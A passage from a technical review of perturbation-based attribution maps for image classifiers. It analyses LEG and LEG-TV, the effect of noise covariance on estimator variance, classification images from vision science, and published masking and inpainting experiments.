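
LEG's use of the known Σ adds variance to its estimate. For independent noise, the formula gives a total variance of (p + 1)|w|²/n, where |w| is the length of w. A blank map has a squared error of |w|², so the estimate is worse than a blank map until n exceeds p + 1, which is about 150,000 runs for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With 784 patches as features, the 6,000 evaluations that Luo and colleagues used would reduce the squared error to about 13% of |w|² for a linear classifier and independent noise.

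If the analyst multiplies the noise by the score without first subtracting f(x₀), the average map stays the same, but the variance gains an extra f(x₀)²Σ⁻¹/n. For an image with a score of 0.9, and noise that changes the score by 0.05, the error variance is about 325 times as large as it would be with the subtraction. *Forward Learning* gives its estimator without the subtraction, which presumably explains part of the high variance it reports.

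The remedy in *Forward Learning* is to add noise only inside a randomly placed rectangle on each run. *Forward Learning* proves that this lowers the variance if every pixel still receives noise as often as before. But if the rectangle covers a tenth of the image, giving each pixel noise that often takes ten times as many evaluations. For a linear classifier with evenly spread weights, the lower variance and the extra evaluations roughly cancel, so for a given accuracy the method needs about as many evaluations as adding noise to the whole image.

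### Independent noise is best on average

Luo and colleagues call independent noise optimal for unpenalized LEG because the error depends on 1/λₘᵢₙ(Σ), where λₘᵢₙ is the smallest variance of the noise in any direction. Stronger noise of any kind also raises λₘᵢₙ, so the argument only works if the total variance is fixed. In that case, λₘᵢₙ is largest when the variance is equal in every direction. The formula for Cov(ĝ) gives a result that doesn't depend on the noise's strength.

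Suppose we know nothing about w, in the sense that its entries are equally large on average and unrelated to one another, so that the average of wwᵀ is τ²I. The average of wᵀΣw is then τ² tr(Σ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal, and the average total variance is

τ²[tr(Σ)tr(Σ⁻¹) + p]/n.

Let s₁ to sₚ be the variances of the noise along its p principal directions. Then tr(Σ) is their sum, tr(Σ⁻¹) is the sum of their reciprocals, and the product is the sum of sᵢ/sⱼ over all i and j. The p terms with i = j are each 1. The others come in pairs, and

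sᵢ/sⱼ + sⱼ/sᵢ ≥ 2,

with equality only if sᵢ = sⱼ. The product is therefore at least p², and it equals p² only when all the variances are the same, which means Σ = σ²I. Independent noise is the unique best choice on average. It also has the lowest error for the least favourable w of a given length.

In the row of four pixels, the average total variance is 20τ²/n for independent noise and 28.5τ²/n for both smooth and checkerboard noise. The gap widens as the picture gets larger. On a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels, both kinds of correlated noise need about 4.7 times as many runs as independent noise to reach the same variance.

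For a particular w the order can be different. Smooth noise slightly beats independent noise for the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), with 18/n against 20/n, and checkerboard noise beats it by the same margin for (1, 1, 1, 1). Each kind of correlated noise does best on maps unlike itself because the score's response to the whole picture interferes with the estimate of any one pixel's weight, and noise that barely changes the score overall interferes less.

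This effect can be very large on large pictures. For the classifier that sums a block of 20 by 20 pixels, with the block in the middle of a 224 by 224 picture, checkerboard noise needs only about a quarter as many runs as independent noise, while smooth noise needs nearly 500 times as many. A classifier with a speckled gradient would be much closer to the average case. Assuming that neighbouring weights are unrelated means treating a speckled map and a map with one solid patch as equally plausible, but most people who make attribution maps expect something closer to the solid patch.

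### Poorly determined fine detail

The first term of Cov(ĝ) is proportional to Σ⁻¹, so the covariance of the map's random error is roughly proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance. The error looks like a checkerboard when the noise is smooth and like soft blotches when the noise is a checkerboard.

If the noise has power S(k) at wave k, the main part of the map's error variance at that wave is (wᵀΣw)/(nS(k)). Smooth noise contains hardly any fine waves, so each run provides little information about how the classifier responds to them. Σ⁻¹ has to multiply that weak signal by a large factor, and it multiplies the chance correlations too. With covariance M⁻¹ on a picture 224 pixels wide, the error in the finest diagonal pattern has a standard deviation about 200 times that in the broadest wave. With the squared-exponential kernel and κ = 3, the ratio exceeds 30,000, and even the computer's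 rounding of the scores can become visible in the map.

Blurring the corrected map hides most of this error but also removes the fine detail, and the coarse part that remains may still be inaccurate. For the 20 by 20 block, smooth noise estimates a wave more accurately than independent noise only if the wave has fewer than about three cycles across the picture. Its estimates of finer waves are worse because the broad blotches cause large swings in the score.

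An analyst who can compute gradients avoids this problem because each run gives the gradient itself. For a linear classifier, a single run under any noise gives w exactly.

### Classification images

Vision scientists developed the same method to study people. In a typical experiment, a person looks at many noisy pictures and decides whether each one contains a faint target. The experimenter averages the noise separately for each combination of target presence and answer. The classification image is the sum of the averages for "yes" answers (hits and false alarms) minus the sum of the averages for "no" answers (misses and correct rejections).

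On the trials without a target, this difference equals the raw covariance map (the covariance between the noise and the yes-or-no answer) divided by P(1 − P), where P is the proportion of yes answers.

*Classification images* (Murray, 2011) reviews fifteen years of this work in vision. Ahumada, who brought the technique into vision research from hearing research, recounts that he and Lovell published what were essentially auditory classification images in 1971. They regressed listeners' ratings on the energy of each frequency component of computer-generated sounds. Listeners weighted the components differently depending on whether a tone was present, which a simple linear filter can't do. In the terms used here, f was nonlinear and its average gradient depended on where the experimenters measured it.

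In *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* (Abbey and Eckstein, 2014), five people looked for a small Gaussian bump in noise with a power spectrum proportional to 1/f^β, where β ranged from 0 (white noise) to 3 and the pixel variance stayed the same. Before averaging the noise fields, Abbey and Eckstein multiplied each one by Σ⁻¹, the same correction as in the LEG formula. They state that the result is an unbiased estimate of the observer's template if the observer applies a linear one, and may be distorted otherwise. Even then, by Stein's identity, the result for Gaussian noise is proportional to the average gradient of the probability of a yes, provided that this probability varies continuously with the picture.

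Their work also shows that an uncorrected map can hide how an observer adjusts for correlated noise. The best possible observer for a target s in Gaussian noise with covariance Σ weights the pixels by Σ⁻¹s. For a target (0, 1, 1, 0) in smooth noise with covariance M⁻¹, these weights are (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5). The negative weights at the ends subtract some of the background brightness that the noise shares with the target area. This observer's uncorrected map is ΣΣ⁻¹s = s, or (0, 1, 1, 0), so the observer would seem to be simply matching the target. The negative weights appear only in the corrected map.

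Conrey and Gold (2009) had people recognise striped patches and three-dimensional objects in different kinds of noise. The observers were most efficient in smooth noise, less so in white noise and least so in high-frequency noise. Their classification images suggested that they used different strategies in smooth and in white noise. A trained network has fixed weights, so it can't adopt a new strategy. If its map changes with the noise, the cause is a missing correction for the noise's correlations, random error, or a change in which inputs around the original image are sampled.

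### Classification images of networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the technique to image classifiers. They showed a small convolutional network a million pictures of pure white noise and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. Each of these maps covers a whole class and describes the network's behaviour around a blank picture, because the noise was not added to a photograph.

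They then used the averages as templates, giving each test digit the label of the template it matched best. This classified 25.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Templates from a logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, didn't look like digits at all but classified 47.6% correctly, so a more recognisable map is evidently not always more informative.

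Borji and Lin also replaced the white noise with structured noise. They described the training images as sums of 960 striped patches, extracted the 250 main patterns in those descriptions, and mixed these patterns at random to make the noise. The digit maps looked more like digits, and their accuracy as templates rose to 35.5%. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell slightly, from 23.7% to 21.7%. Borji and Lin give the least-squares correction for correlated noise in their background section, but they seem to have computed these maps as plain averages. If so, each digit map is a mixture of 250 patterns taken from pictures of digits, and some of its resemblance to a digit must come from the noise.

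The same doubt applies to the fastest result. With noise from a briefly trained autoencoder, about 100 pictures were enough to produce recognisable maps, compared with about 10,000 for white noise. The autoencoder's noise already contained faint digits, so some of this reduction comes from the noise rather than from information about the network.

White noise revealed a hidden fault in a digit classifier. Borji and Lin added a 3 by 3 mark to the corner of half the zeros in a training set and relabelled those pictures as ones. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but misclassified every marked zero. Its classification images, made with white noise, had a strong spot where the mark was, while gradients averaged over the training pictures had only a weak one. A mark that small is mostly fine detail, which smooth noise would rarely produce. With smooth noise, a raw map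 would blur the spot, and a corrected map could hide it in checkerboard error.

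## Why can a smooth attribution map call for checkerboard noise?

Independent noise is the best choice on average if the analyst knows nothing about the true map. Luo and colleagues instead assume that the pixels that matter form one or a few contiguous areas, so that the true map consists of flat regions with jumps at their borders. This smoothness assumption, which applies to the attribution map rather than the perturbed image, leads to checkerboard noise.

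### A map with few jumps

Let c = (1/n)(y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ) be the raw covariance map from n runs. Plain LEG, the linear fit to the score changes, solves Σg = c exactly. LEG-TV accepts any map that solves this equation approximately, and picks the one with the smallest total variation:

minimise over g: ‖Dg‖₁

subject to: ‖D⁺ᵀ(c − Σg)‖∞ ≤ L_tv.

The objective ‖Dg‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values of g. In the constraint, ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, and D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D, which turns a list of differences back into the zero-mean image that fits them best. D⁺ has one column for each pair of neighbours. That column is the image that comes closest to having a jump of one unit between those two pixels and no other jump anywhere. For the middle pair in a row of four pixels, it is (½, ½, −½, −½). The constraint multiplies the mismatch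 c − Σg by each of these step patterns and allows no result to exceed L_tv. (L_tv is the limit that the paper calls L. It has nothing to do with the graph Laplacian.)

With L_tv = 0, the program returns the plain LEG map, up to a constant added to every pixel. Luo and colleagues prove this for any noise that has uniform brightening as one of its principal directions, which includes independent noise and noise with covariance M. As L_tv grows, the map loses its small jumps, and it becomes blank at a value called L_max. They set L_tv to 0.1 or 0.3 times L_max in their demonstrations.

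Absolute values and limits of this kind make the problem a linear program, which standard software can solve. Solving it for a 28 by 28 pixel image took less than three seconds on an ordinary eight-core computer. This requires no runs of the classifier beyond those that produced c. Luo and colleagues point out that a company with privacy concerns could compute c itself and send it with the prediction, without revealing the thousands of individual scores.

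### The number of evaluations

Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the error of LEG-TV. Let g* be the LEG map that infinitely many runs would give, g̃ the LEG-TV estimate, and s the number of neighbouring pairs between which g* jumps. For a suitable L_tv, and with probability 1 − ε,

‖g* − g̃ − m1‖² ≤ (1/κ)(C_p/C_d)√(s log(p/ε)/n).

The constant m is included because neither the objective nor the constraint determines the map's average. C_p is proportional to p^¼, C_d is the smallest nonzero singular value of D, and κ depends on the noise. Because C_p² grows as √p, Luo and colleagues conclude that about s√p evaluations are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The plain estimate needs about p evaluations.

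The saving depends on how many jumps the map has. A square object k pixels wide has s = 4k jumps around its outline, so s√p is smaller than p only if the object is narrower than a quarter of the picture's width. The unknown constants multiplying both expressions could raise or lower this limit.

The proof in the supplement doesn't fully support the theorem, because it bounds the length of the error, while the theorem puts the same bound on the squared length. The theorem still follows from the proof when the bound is below 1, since squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller, but not when the bound is above 1.

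The figure of s√p also leaves out C_d, which shrinks as the picture gets larger. On a square picture C_d is about π/√p, so the total squared error requires a number of evaluations proportional to s√p × p. The s√p figure applies only to the squared error averaged over the pixels, and even that depends on a mistake in the proof. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its mean. The bound should contain the square of ‖D⁺‖₁, the largest sum of absolute values in any column of D⁺, but the supplement has the first power. With the square, the averaged error requires about s × p evaluations, which is more than the plain estimate needs.

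The method probably needs far fewer evaluations than this. McDiarmid's inequality assumes that the errors at all pixels add up in the worst way. With independent Gaussian noise and a linear classifier, the random error in the constraint depends instead on the Euclidean length of each column of D⁺. *Optimal rates for total variation denoising* (2016) proves that this length grows no faster than √(log p) on a two-dimensional grid of p pixels, though it grows as √p on a single row. For images, a sharper proof could therefore remove most of the growth with p in the number of evaluations required.

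### From κ to the covariance matrix

The theorem favours noise with a large κ. Take any error v in the map, shifted so that its values average zero. Then κ is the smallest value of

vᵀΣv / vᵀLv

over all errors that have at least half of their total variation at the true map's jumps. The numerator is the variance that the noise gives to a linear classifier with weights v, so it measures how strongly the error shows up in the scores. The denominator is the sum of squared jumps in v. A small κ means that the map could contain a jagged error that the scores hardly reveal.

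To find a good Σ, Luo and colleagues write D = UΘVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, in which U and V have orthonormal columns and Θ is diagonal. They propose the covariance

Σ = σ²(VΘ²Vᵀ + 11ᵀ/p).

This is a matrix the reader has already met. Since UᵀU = I,

L = DᵀD = VΘUᵀUΘVᵀ = VΘ²Vᵀ,

so the proposed covariance is exactly σ²M. For every zero-mean v, the numerator is then σ²vᵀLv, the ratio is σ² whatever the error looks like, and κ = σ².

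Noise with this covariance is easy to draw. Each pair of neighbouring pixels gets its own Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, which is added to one pixel and subtracted from the other. A single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ/√p is then added to every pixel. An inner pixel belongs to four pairs, so its variance is about 4σ². It shares one number with each neighbour, with the opposite sign, so their covariance is about −σ² and their correlation about −1/4. Pixels further apart are practically uncorrelated. On a large grid, −1/4 is the strongest negative correlation that is the same for all four neighbours and zero for all other pixels.

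The result is checkerboard noise. On a 28 by 28 grid, the finest pattern, in which neighbours alternate both across and down, has about 630 times the variance of the broadest non-constant one. The supplement describes a "checkerboard pattern" in a sample of the noise. On a grid, the principal directions are the cosine waves used to construct smooth noise, or mixtures of waves that have the same variance. The main paper instead compares them to Haar wavelets, which are blocky patterns with sharp edges.

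### Finding an edge by contrast

Two neighbouring pixels show why a flat map needs this noise. If their weights are g₁ and g₂, their contribution to the change in the score is

g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ = ½(g₁ + g₂)(z₁ + z₂) + ½(g₁ − g₂)(z₁ − z₂).

The jump g₁ − g₂ affects the score only through the contrast z₁ − z₂. Smooth noise keeps this contrast small, so the scores contain little information about the jump. If we assume that the map is flat almost everywhere, we need to locate its few jumps, which requires noise with strong contrasts between neighbours.

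The matrix L is therefore the noise covariance when we assume a smooth map, whereas it was the inverse of the noise covariance when we assumed smooth changes to the picture. This is because the unknowns for a smooth map are the differences in Dg, and measuring them requires noise that varies along them.

With covariance σ²M the whole program also becomes simpler. The definition of the pseudo-inverse gives D⁺ᵀMg = Dg for any map g. Since c = Σĝ, where ĝ is the plain LEG map, the constraint turns into

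‖D(ĝ − g)‖∞ ≤ L_tv/σ².

Every jump in the new map must be within L_tv/σ² of the corresponding jump in the plain map. In a single row of pixels, LEG-TV moves each jump towards zero by L_tv/σ² and sets smaller jumps to zero. On a two-dimensional grid, it can't adjust each jump independently, because the differences around any square of four pixels must add up to zero.

Suppose the true weights in a row of four are (0, 1, 1, 0) and plain LEG returns (0.1, 1.1, 0.9, −0.1). The jumps between neighboring values are 1.0, −0.2 and −1.0. The largest is 1.0, so setting L_tv to 0.3 L_max allows each jump to shrink by up to 0.3, which leaves 0.7, 0 and −0.7. If we keep the average at 0.5, the new map is (0.15, 0.85, 0.85, 0.15). LEG-TV correctly recovers the flat region in the middle but understates its contrast with its surroundings, and the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.09. The penalty helps when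 random error is large compared with the jumps, which it isn't in this example.

The simplified constraint also explains why, as Luo and colleagues say, the L_tv from their theorem often gives estimates that are too conservative. For their digit examples (20,000 evaluations and a noise level of 0.01), L_tv is about 0.12 with ε = 0.05. If the noise level is a fraction of the pixel range, dividing L_tv by σ² = 0.0001 gives a threshold of about 1,200, and the constraint would delete every jump smaller than that. The score can change by at most 2, so the map would almost always be blank.

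Setting L_tv to a fixed fraction of L_max avoids blank maps, but the theorem that LEG-TV is consistent (that it converges to the true map) doesn't cover this choice. In the theorem, L_tv shrinks towards zero as the number of evaluations grows, so the distortion disappears. L_max instead approaches a fixed value, so setting L_tv to 0.3 L_max leaves the map distorted however many times the analyst runs the classifier.

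When a map is made of broad regions, studying it with broad blotches of noise increases the random error that comes from the rest of the picture. Blotches would still be the best choice if each score had its own measurement error, because a blotch shifts all the pixels of a region together and produces a large, clear response, but the scores of most classifiers have no such error.

### The gain at equal pixel variance

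Luo and colleagues call κ = σ² the maximal value "without any additional assumptions on S", the set of true jumps, but they don't hold the noise strength fixed. Doubling any covariance matrix doubles κ, so a fair comparison requires equal pixel variances.

The table gives κ for an average pixel variance of 1. The minimum is over all errors, not only those with half of their total variation at the true jumps.

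| Noise | Row of 4 pixels | 28 by 28 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (M) | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Independent | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Smooth (M⁻¹) | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The worst error for independent noise is the finest pattern the grid allows, because it has the largest sum of squared jumps for its length. For the row of four, this pattern's vᵀLv is 3.41 times its vᵀv, and 1/3.41 is 0.29. The problem is worse with smooth noise, which also has its smallest variance along this pattern.

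No other covariance can do much better than M by this criterion. If κ is the smallest ratio, then Σ − κL has no negative variance in any zero-mean direction, which mathematicians write as Σ ⪰ κL. Adding up the variances over all these directions gives

tr Σ ≥ κ tr L, so κ ≤ tr Σ / tr L.

The trace of L is twice the number of neighbouring pairs, or 3,024 on the 28 by 28 grid. With Σ = σ²M, the trace of Σ is 3,025σ², so κ = σ² is below the limit by only one part in 3,025, which is the share of the variance that goes to average brightness. This share matters more on tiny pictures. In the row of four, the limit is 0.67 rather than 0.57.

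Checkerboard noise is therefore the best choice here, but it improves κ over independent noise by a factor of about two at most. The bound on the error's length is proportional to 1/(κ√n), so doubling κ would cut the evaluations in the bound by a factor of four. The gain can be smaller because κ for independent noise rises once we exclude errors that the method can't make, while under checkerboard noise κ is the same for every error. In a map with one flat block, a checkerboard error across the whole picture is excluded because almost none of its jumps lie on the block's outline. A wrong value at one corner of the block remains, because two of its four jumps lie on the outline. Its ratio under independent noise is 0.25, almost the same as the 0.26 for checkerboard noise.

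Even that advantage concerns the error in the jumps. For the error in the map itself, the proof gives a different ranking if one skips κ. An intermediate step holds for every Σ that has uniform brightening as a principal direction:

vᵀΣv ≤ 4L_tv√s ‖Dv‖.

With covariance σ²M, the left side is σ²‖Dv‖², so ‖Dv‖ is at most 4L_tv√s/σ². Dividing by C_d, which is 0.112 on the 28 by 28 grid, converts this limit on the jumps into a limit of 36L_tv√s/σ² on the length of the map's error. Independent noise of the same average variance has covariance 3.86σ²I. Since ‖Dv‖ never exceeds √8‖v‖, the same step directly limits the error's length to 2.9L_tv√s/σ², about a twelfth as much. These upper limits can't show which noise works better in practice, but they do show that the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for checkerboard noise in the error it is meant to bound.

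A direct calculation gives the proposal more support. Suppose a linear classifier sums a 10 by 10 block in a 28 by 28 picture, and plain LEG is used to estimate the difference between two neighbouring weights. The variance of that estimate is about 200/n with independent noise and averages about 27/n with checkerboard noise, so checkerboard noise needs only about a seventh as many runs. Most of the gain comes from the classifier's weak response to checkerboard noise, as with the 20 by 20 block earlier. If the weights of neighbouring pixels are unrelated, the two kinds of noise give about equally accurate estimates of such differences. The benefit therefore depends more on whether the classifier's weights form flat regions than on the doubling of κ.

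### Patches in the published program

The documentation of the published program, *LEG (Linearly Estimated Gradient)*, matches the paper on this point. One function builds D for the grid, another creates a covariance matrix "designed for the differencing matrix D", and a third draws Gaussian noise from it. Choosing plain LEG or LEG-TV only switches the penalty on or off. An analyst can also draw the noise in opposite pairs, z and −z. The effect of the classifier's curvature at x₀ then cancels in the difference between the two scores, so it doesn't add to the random error.

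To limit memory and time, the program downsamples a photograph to a coarse grid before applying D, then enlarges the results. With the 8 by 8 patches that Luo and colleagues used for ImageNet, the grid is 28 by 28, the same size as a handwritten-digit image. According to the documentation, a large grid will exhaust the computer's memory. For 224 by 224 pixels, D would take about 40 gigabytes if the computer stored every entry. The worst-case time for the linear program grows as p^3.5, so 64 times as many pixels could take two million times as long.

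The calculations for the 28 by 28 grid also apply to these photographs, except that each "pixel" is a square of 64 real pixels that all change together. Most adjacent pixels therefore get the same noise, instead of tending to get noise of opposite sign. Only adjacent pixels on opposite sides of a patch border, about 12% of all pairs, have a correlation of about −1/4. The average over all adjacent pairs is about 0.85, which is higher than the 0.79 of full-resolution smooth noise with covariance M⁻¹. The strongest pattern repeats only 14 times across the photograph and 14 times down it. The results for LEG on photographs therefore apply to a coarse checkerboard and do not show how noise that alternates from pixel to pixel would perform.

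### The case for the penalty

Luo and colleagues penalise total variation to make the important regions easy to see and to reduce the random error of the estimate. The second reason is somewhat convincing at high resolution, where *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* warns that the error can lead to vastly inconsistent conclusions about the same picture. An analyst with 10,000 evaluations and 50,000 unknown weights has to assume something about how the weights are related.

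Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) give a reason that doesn't depend on how maps look to people, in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. Their maps are masks learned without regression on noise. For a chosen label, they search for a small set of pixels that still makes the network predict that label when pasted onto another, randomly chosen picture. They then test the map by keeping only its highest-ranked pixels, greying out the rest, and averaging the network's probability for the label over all possible numbers of kept pixels.

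A good method should pass this test for the right labels and no others. Gupta and colleagues call a method complete if its maps can justify every label to which the network gives a high probability, and sound if they can't justify labels with a low probability. In one photograph, the network gave a probability of 0.67 to "desk" and 0.13 to "desktop computer". A mask with a weak total variation penalty raised the probability of "desktop computer" to 0.29. A penalty ten times as strong gave 0.15, close to the original 0.13.

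The same happened across 1,000 pictures from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and use the worst label for each picture. Making the penalty ten times as strong raised soundness from 0.65 to 0.84 and lowered completeness only from 0.87 to 0.84. Coarse masks also helped. Soundness fell to 0.58 when Gupta and colleagues learned the mask at full resolution instead of enlarging it from a grid a quarter as wide. The 8 by 8 patches in LEG may well have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have measured it.

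Even a random ranking of the pixels reached a soundness of 0.69, because a useless map can't justify a wrong label either. One earlier method reached 0.84 by returning the same mask for every label. The stronger penalty also did slightly worse on the paper's other tests. For example, the insertion score fell from 0.80 to 0.74. This score is the average probability as pixels return to a grey picture in order of importance.

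Gupta and colleagues also prove a result for linear classifiers whose inputs aren't images. They shuffle the input's coordinates at random and allow only maps that mark one unbroken interval of a suitable length. With high probability, some interval then supports the correct label and none supports the wrong one. If maps could mark any set of coordinates, one could always justify the wrong label by picking those that happen to favour it.

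The restriction in this theorem works because it leaves few maps to choose from, and so little room for picking out convenient evidence. Its success can't depend on real objects having smooth outlines, because the shuffling destroys any spatial structure in the input. This is a good argument for restricting maps in some way, but it gives no reason to think that a classifier's true weights form flat regions.

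### The case against it

LEG-TV draws flat regions even when the true weights don't form them. For example, suppose the weights in a row of 20 pixels rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 over the first eleven pixels and are 0 for the other nine, and we use checkerboard noise, unlimited evaluations, and L_tv = 0.3 L_max. The largest jump is the drop from 1 to 0, so the program deletes every jump smaller than 0.3 and shrinks the drop to 0.7. The average stays the same, so the map assigns 0.59 to each of the first eleven pixels and −0.11 to each of the last nine. The first pixel, which has no effect on the score, gets the same value as the eleventh, which has the largest effect. A reader would see a clearly bounded object and couldn't tell that the penalty had produced it.

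The kind of noise affects which details the penalty removes. Under independent noise, a single pixel with weight h can vanish from the map once L_tv reaches σ²h/4, while a square block with the same weight survives until L_tv is larger by a factor roughly equal to the block's width. At 0.3 L_max, an influential pixel can disappear just because the image also contains an equally influential 10 by 10 block. Under checkerboard noise, the pixel and the block both vanish when L_tv reaches σ²h, because the constraint depends only on the height of a jump. Someone looking for a hidden mark of 3 by 3 pixels, like the one Borji and Lin planted in their digits, would therefore be less likely to lose it, which is an underrated advantage of the proposed covariance.

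Gupta and colleagues warn that the penalty isn't a full solution. For a photograph of a bird that their network classified correctly with at least 99% confidence, they learned a penalised mask for the label "frog". The network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001 for the original photograph, but an average of about 0.71 for the masked pictures. A map can therefore be compact and tidy even when the network gives its label almost no probability on the original image.

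The penalty also complicates the usual checks. One common check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones to see whether the attribution map loses its structure, as it should. Luo and colleagues expected LEG-TV to return a blank map, partly because the penalty would smooth away small artefacts, so a blank map could reflect the penalty as much as the network. They noticed this problem and repeated the check with plain LEG, and the result is convincing because those maps also became noisy or nearly zero.

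Measures of visual quality have no such safeguard. For example, *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) measures the noise in a map by its total variation, adjusted for scale. That is reasonable for comparing methods that don't minimise total variation. LEG-TV minimises it directly, so a low value shows that the solver worked and isn't evidence that the classifier relies on flat regions.

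## Do spatially structured perturbations give better attributions in experiments?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes only the covariance of the noise and keeps the classifier, images and estimator the same. The closest tests change more than the covariance, or use perturbations that aren't additive Gaussian noise, such as smooth masks and patches filled in by another network. How much we can learn about correlated noise from each test depends on what the researchers held fixed.

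### Covering up the important patches

Luo and colleagues compared LEG and LEG-TV with four other methods on VGG-19, using 500 random photographs from ImageNet's test set. They gradually covered each photograph, starting with the most important parts according to each method's map, and recorded the share they had to cover before the network's top label changed. A smaller share indicates a better map.

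The competing methods included LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP works similarly to LIME but weights the pictures so that its coefficients approach Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages a part's contribution over all combinations of the other parts. C-Shapley approximates the same values with less computation. GradCam uses the network's internal gradients and activations. Every method except GradCam used 6,000 evaluations.

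Luo and colleagues masked the pixels in four ways. Distance-100 masking shifts each pixel by 100 grey levels, down where the map is positive and up where it is negative. The other three replace the pixel with black, the picture's average colour, or a random value. The table gives the average share of the picture masked, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Method | Distance-100 | Black-out | Mean | Noise |
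|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | 0.163 (0.012) | 0.062 (0.005) | 0.118 (0.006) | 0.069 (0.004) |
| LEG-TV | 0.170 (0.012) | 0.056 (0.004) | 0.116 (0.006) | 0.068 (0.004) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.251 (0.017) | 0.059 (0.004) | 0.074 (0.004) | 0.060 (0.003) |
| LIME | 0.269 (0.016) | 0.111 (0.008) | 0.161 (0.010) | 0.084 (0.006) |
| C-Shapley | 0.380 (0.018) | 0.101 (0.006) | 0.131 (0.007) | 0.105 (0.006) |
| GradCam | 0.318 (0.018) | 0.086 (0.006) | 0.115 (0.007) | 0.089 (0.006) |

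LEG-TV clearly beats KernelSHAP under Distance-100 masking but clearly loses to it under mean masking. Under black-out and noise masking, the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The mean-masking results contradict Luo and colleagues' conclusion that their methods consistently outperform the others.

The reversal probably occurs because the two methods estimate different things. LEG estimates how the score changes as a patch gets brighter or darker, which is the kind of change Distance-100 masking makes. KernelSHAP estimates the effect of replacing a region, which is closer to mean masking. This explanation holds only if the masking used the sign of LEG's map in each colour channel, rather than the maps that Luo and colleagues display, which add up absolute values and so have no signs.

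The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. Under Distance-100 masking, KernelSHAP and LIME reduced the network's confidence faster than LEG over the first 2% of the picture, then levelled off, and LEG overtook them. Luo and colleagues introduced the share of the picture that must be masked to change the label to compare methods whose curves cross like this. A measure that gave most weight to the top 2% of pixels would have favoured KernelSHAP and LIME.

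LEG and LEG-TV score almost the same in all four columns, so the total variation penalty had no measurable effect in this test. Luo and colleagues designed the checkerboard covariance for LEG-TV, and they don't say whether plain LEG used it here too. They also didn't run LEG-TV with independent noise. The comparisons with other methods can't isolate the effect of correlated noise either, since LIME and KernelSHAP use superpixels instead of 8 by 8 patches and remove regions instead of adding noise. C-Shapley used the same patches and number of evaluations as LEG, but its perturbation and formula are both different.

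The supplement by Luo and colleagues adds a test on the first 100 pictures of a handwritten-digit test set. LEG and LEG-TV did best under three of four maskings. KernelSHAP, which now had to treat every pixel as a separate feature, did worse than before. This test also has no condition with independent noise.

### Maps of a network with random weights

In their random-weights check, Luo and colleagues randomised VGG-19 one layer after another, starting from the last. They used 30 photographs from the web to avoid images the network might have trained on. The LEG-TV maps began to lose their pattern after one or two layers were randomised, and were blank or looked like random speckle once the randomisation reached the first convolutional layer. Plain LEG's maps lost their pattern after two or three layers.

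An edge detector would fail this check, because it draws the same outlines whatever the network's weights are. Passing it is a minimum requirement, and Luo and colleagues judged the maps by eye. The check also can't rank covariances, because a map corrected by Σ⁻¹ estimates the gradient of a blurred network under any Gaussian noise, and that gradient changes when the weights change. An uncorrected map made with correlated noise is riskier, because its blotches or checkerboards come partly from Σ and would survive the randomisation.

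### Filling a gap from its surroundings

Another way to use the correlations in photographs is to remove a patch and replace it with something its surroundings make likely. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) did this in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. They modelled small windows of photographs as multivariate Gaussians. If a are the pixels to remove, b are the pixels around them, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the window, then a given b is Gaussian with

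mean μₐ + ΣₐᵦΣᵦᵦ⁻¹(b − μᵦ) and covariance Σₐₐ − ΣₐᵦΣᵦᵦ⁻¹Σᵦₐ.

They drew several replacements for the patch from this distribution, averaged the network's predictions on them, and measured the patch's importance as the change from the original prediction.

Neighbouring pixels in Huang and Mumford's photographs have a correlation of about 0.95, so with this method, knowing one neighbour reduces the standard deviation of a pixel's replacement from 0.79 to 0.79 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.25. A pixel that its surroundings predict well therefore hardly changes and gets a low importance, even if the classifier is very sensitive to it. Additive noise with the covariance of photographs avoids this because it changes every pixel by the same typical amount and changes neighbouring pixels together.

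Zintgraf and colleagues compared this conditional sampling with sampling that ignores the surroundings, keeping the classifier and window size fixed. The conditional maps looked more sharply focused on the object. This comparison isolates the effect of the perturbation, but they judged the maps by eye on example pictures, and both methods replace one patch at a time instead of adding noise everywhere.

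Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, replaced the Gaussian model with an inpainter, a neural network trained to complete missing parts of photographs. They took three attribution methods and changed only how the removed regions were filled in. The first method slides a grey patch across the picture, and the second is LIME. The third, MP2, is their simplified version of an older method and grows a blurred region until the class probability falls to chance. They used a ResNet-50 classifier and 2,000 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly.

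| Method | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion score, usual fill | Deletion score, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The localisation error is the share of pictures for which a box drawn around the map's high values fails to match the annotated box around the object. The deletion score is the average class probability as the map's highest-ranked pixels are set to zero. Both improve with inpainting in all three methods. For MP2, the localisation error falls by 0.37 percentage points, which is too small to mean much on 2,000 pictures. The simplification that produced MP2 had lowered the error by about 5 points without inpainting. The sliding patch improves most, but even with inpainting it is only about as good as drawing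 the box around the whole picture. The paper gives the error for that box as 39.7% in one place and 38.56% in another.

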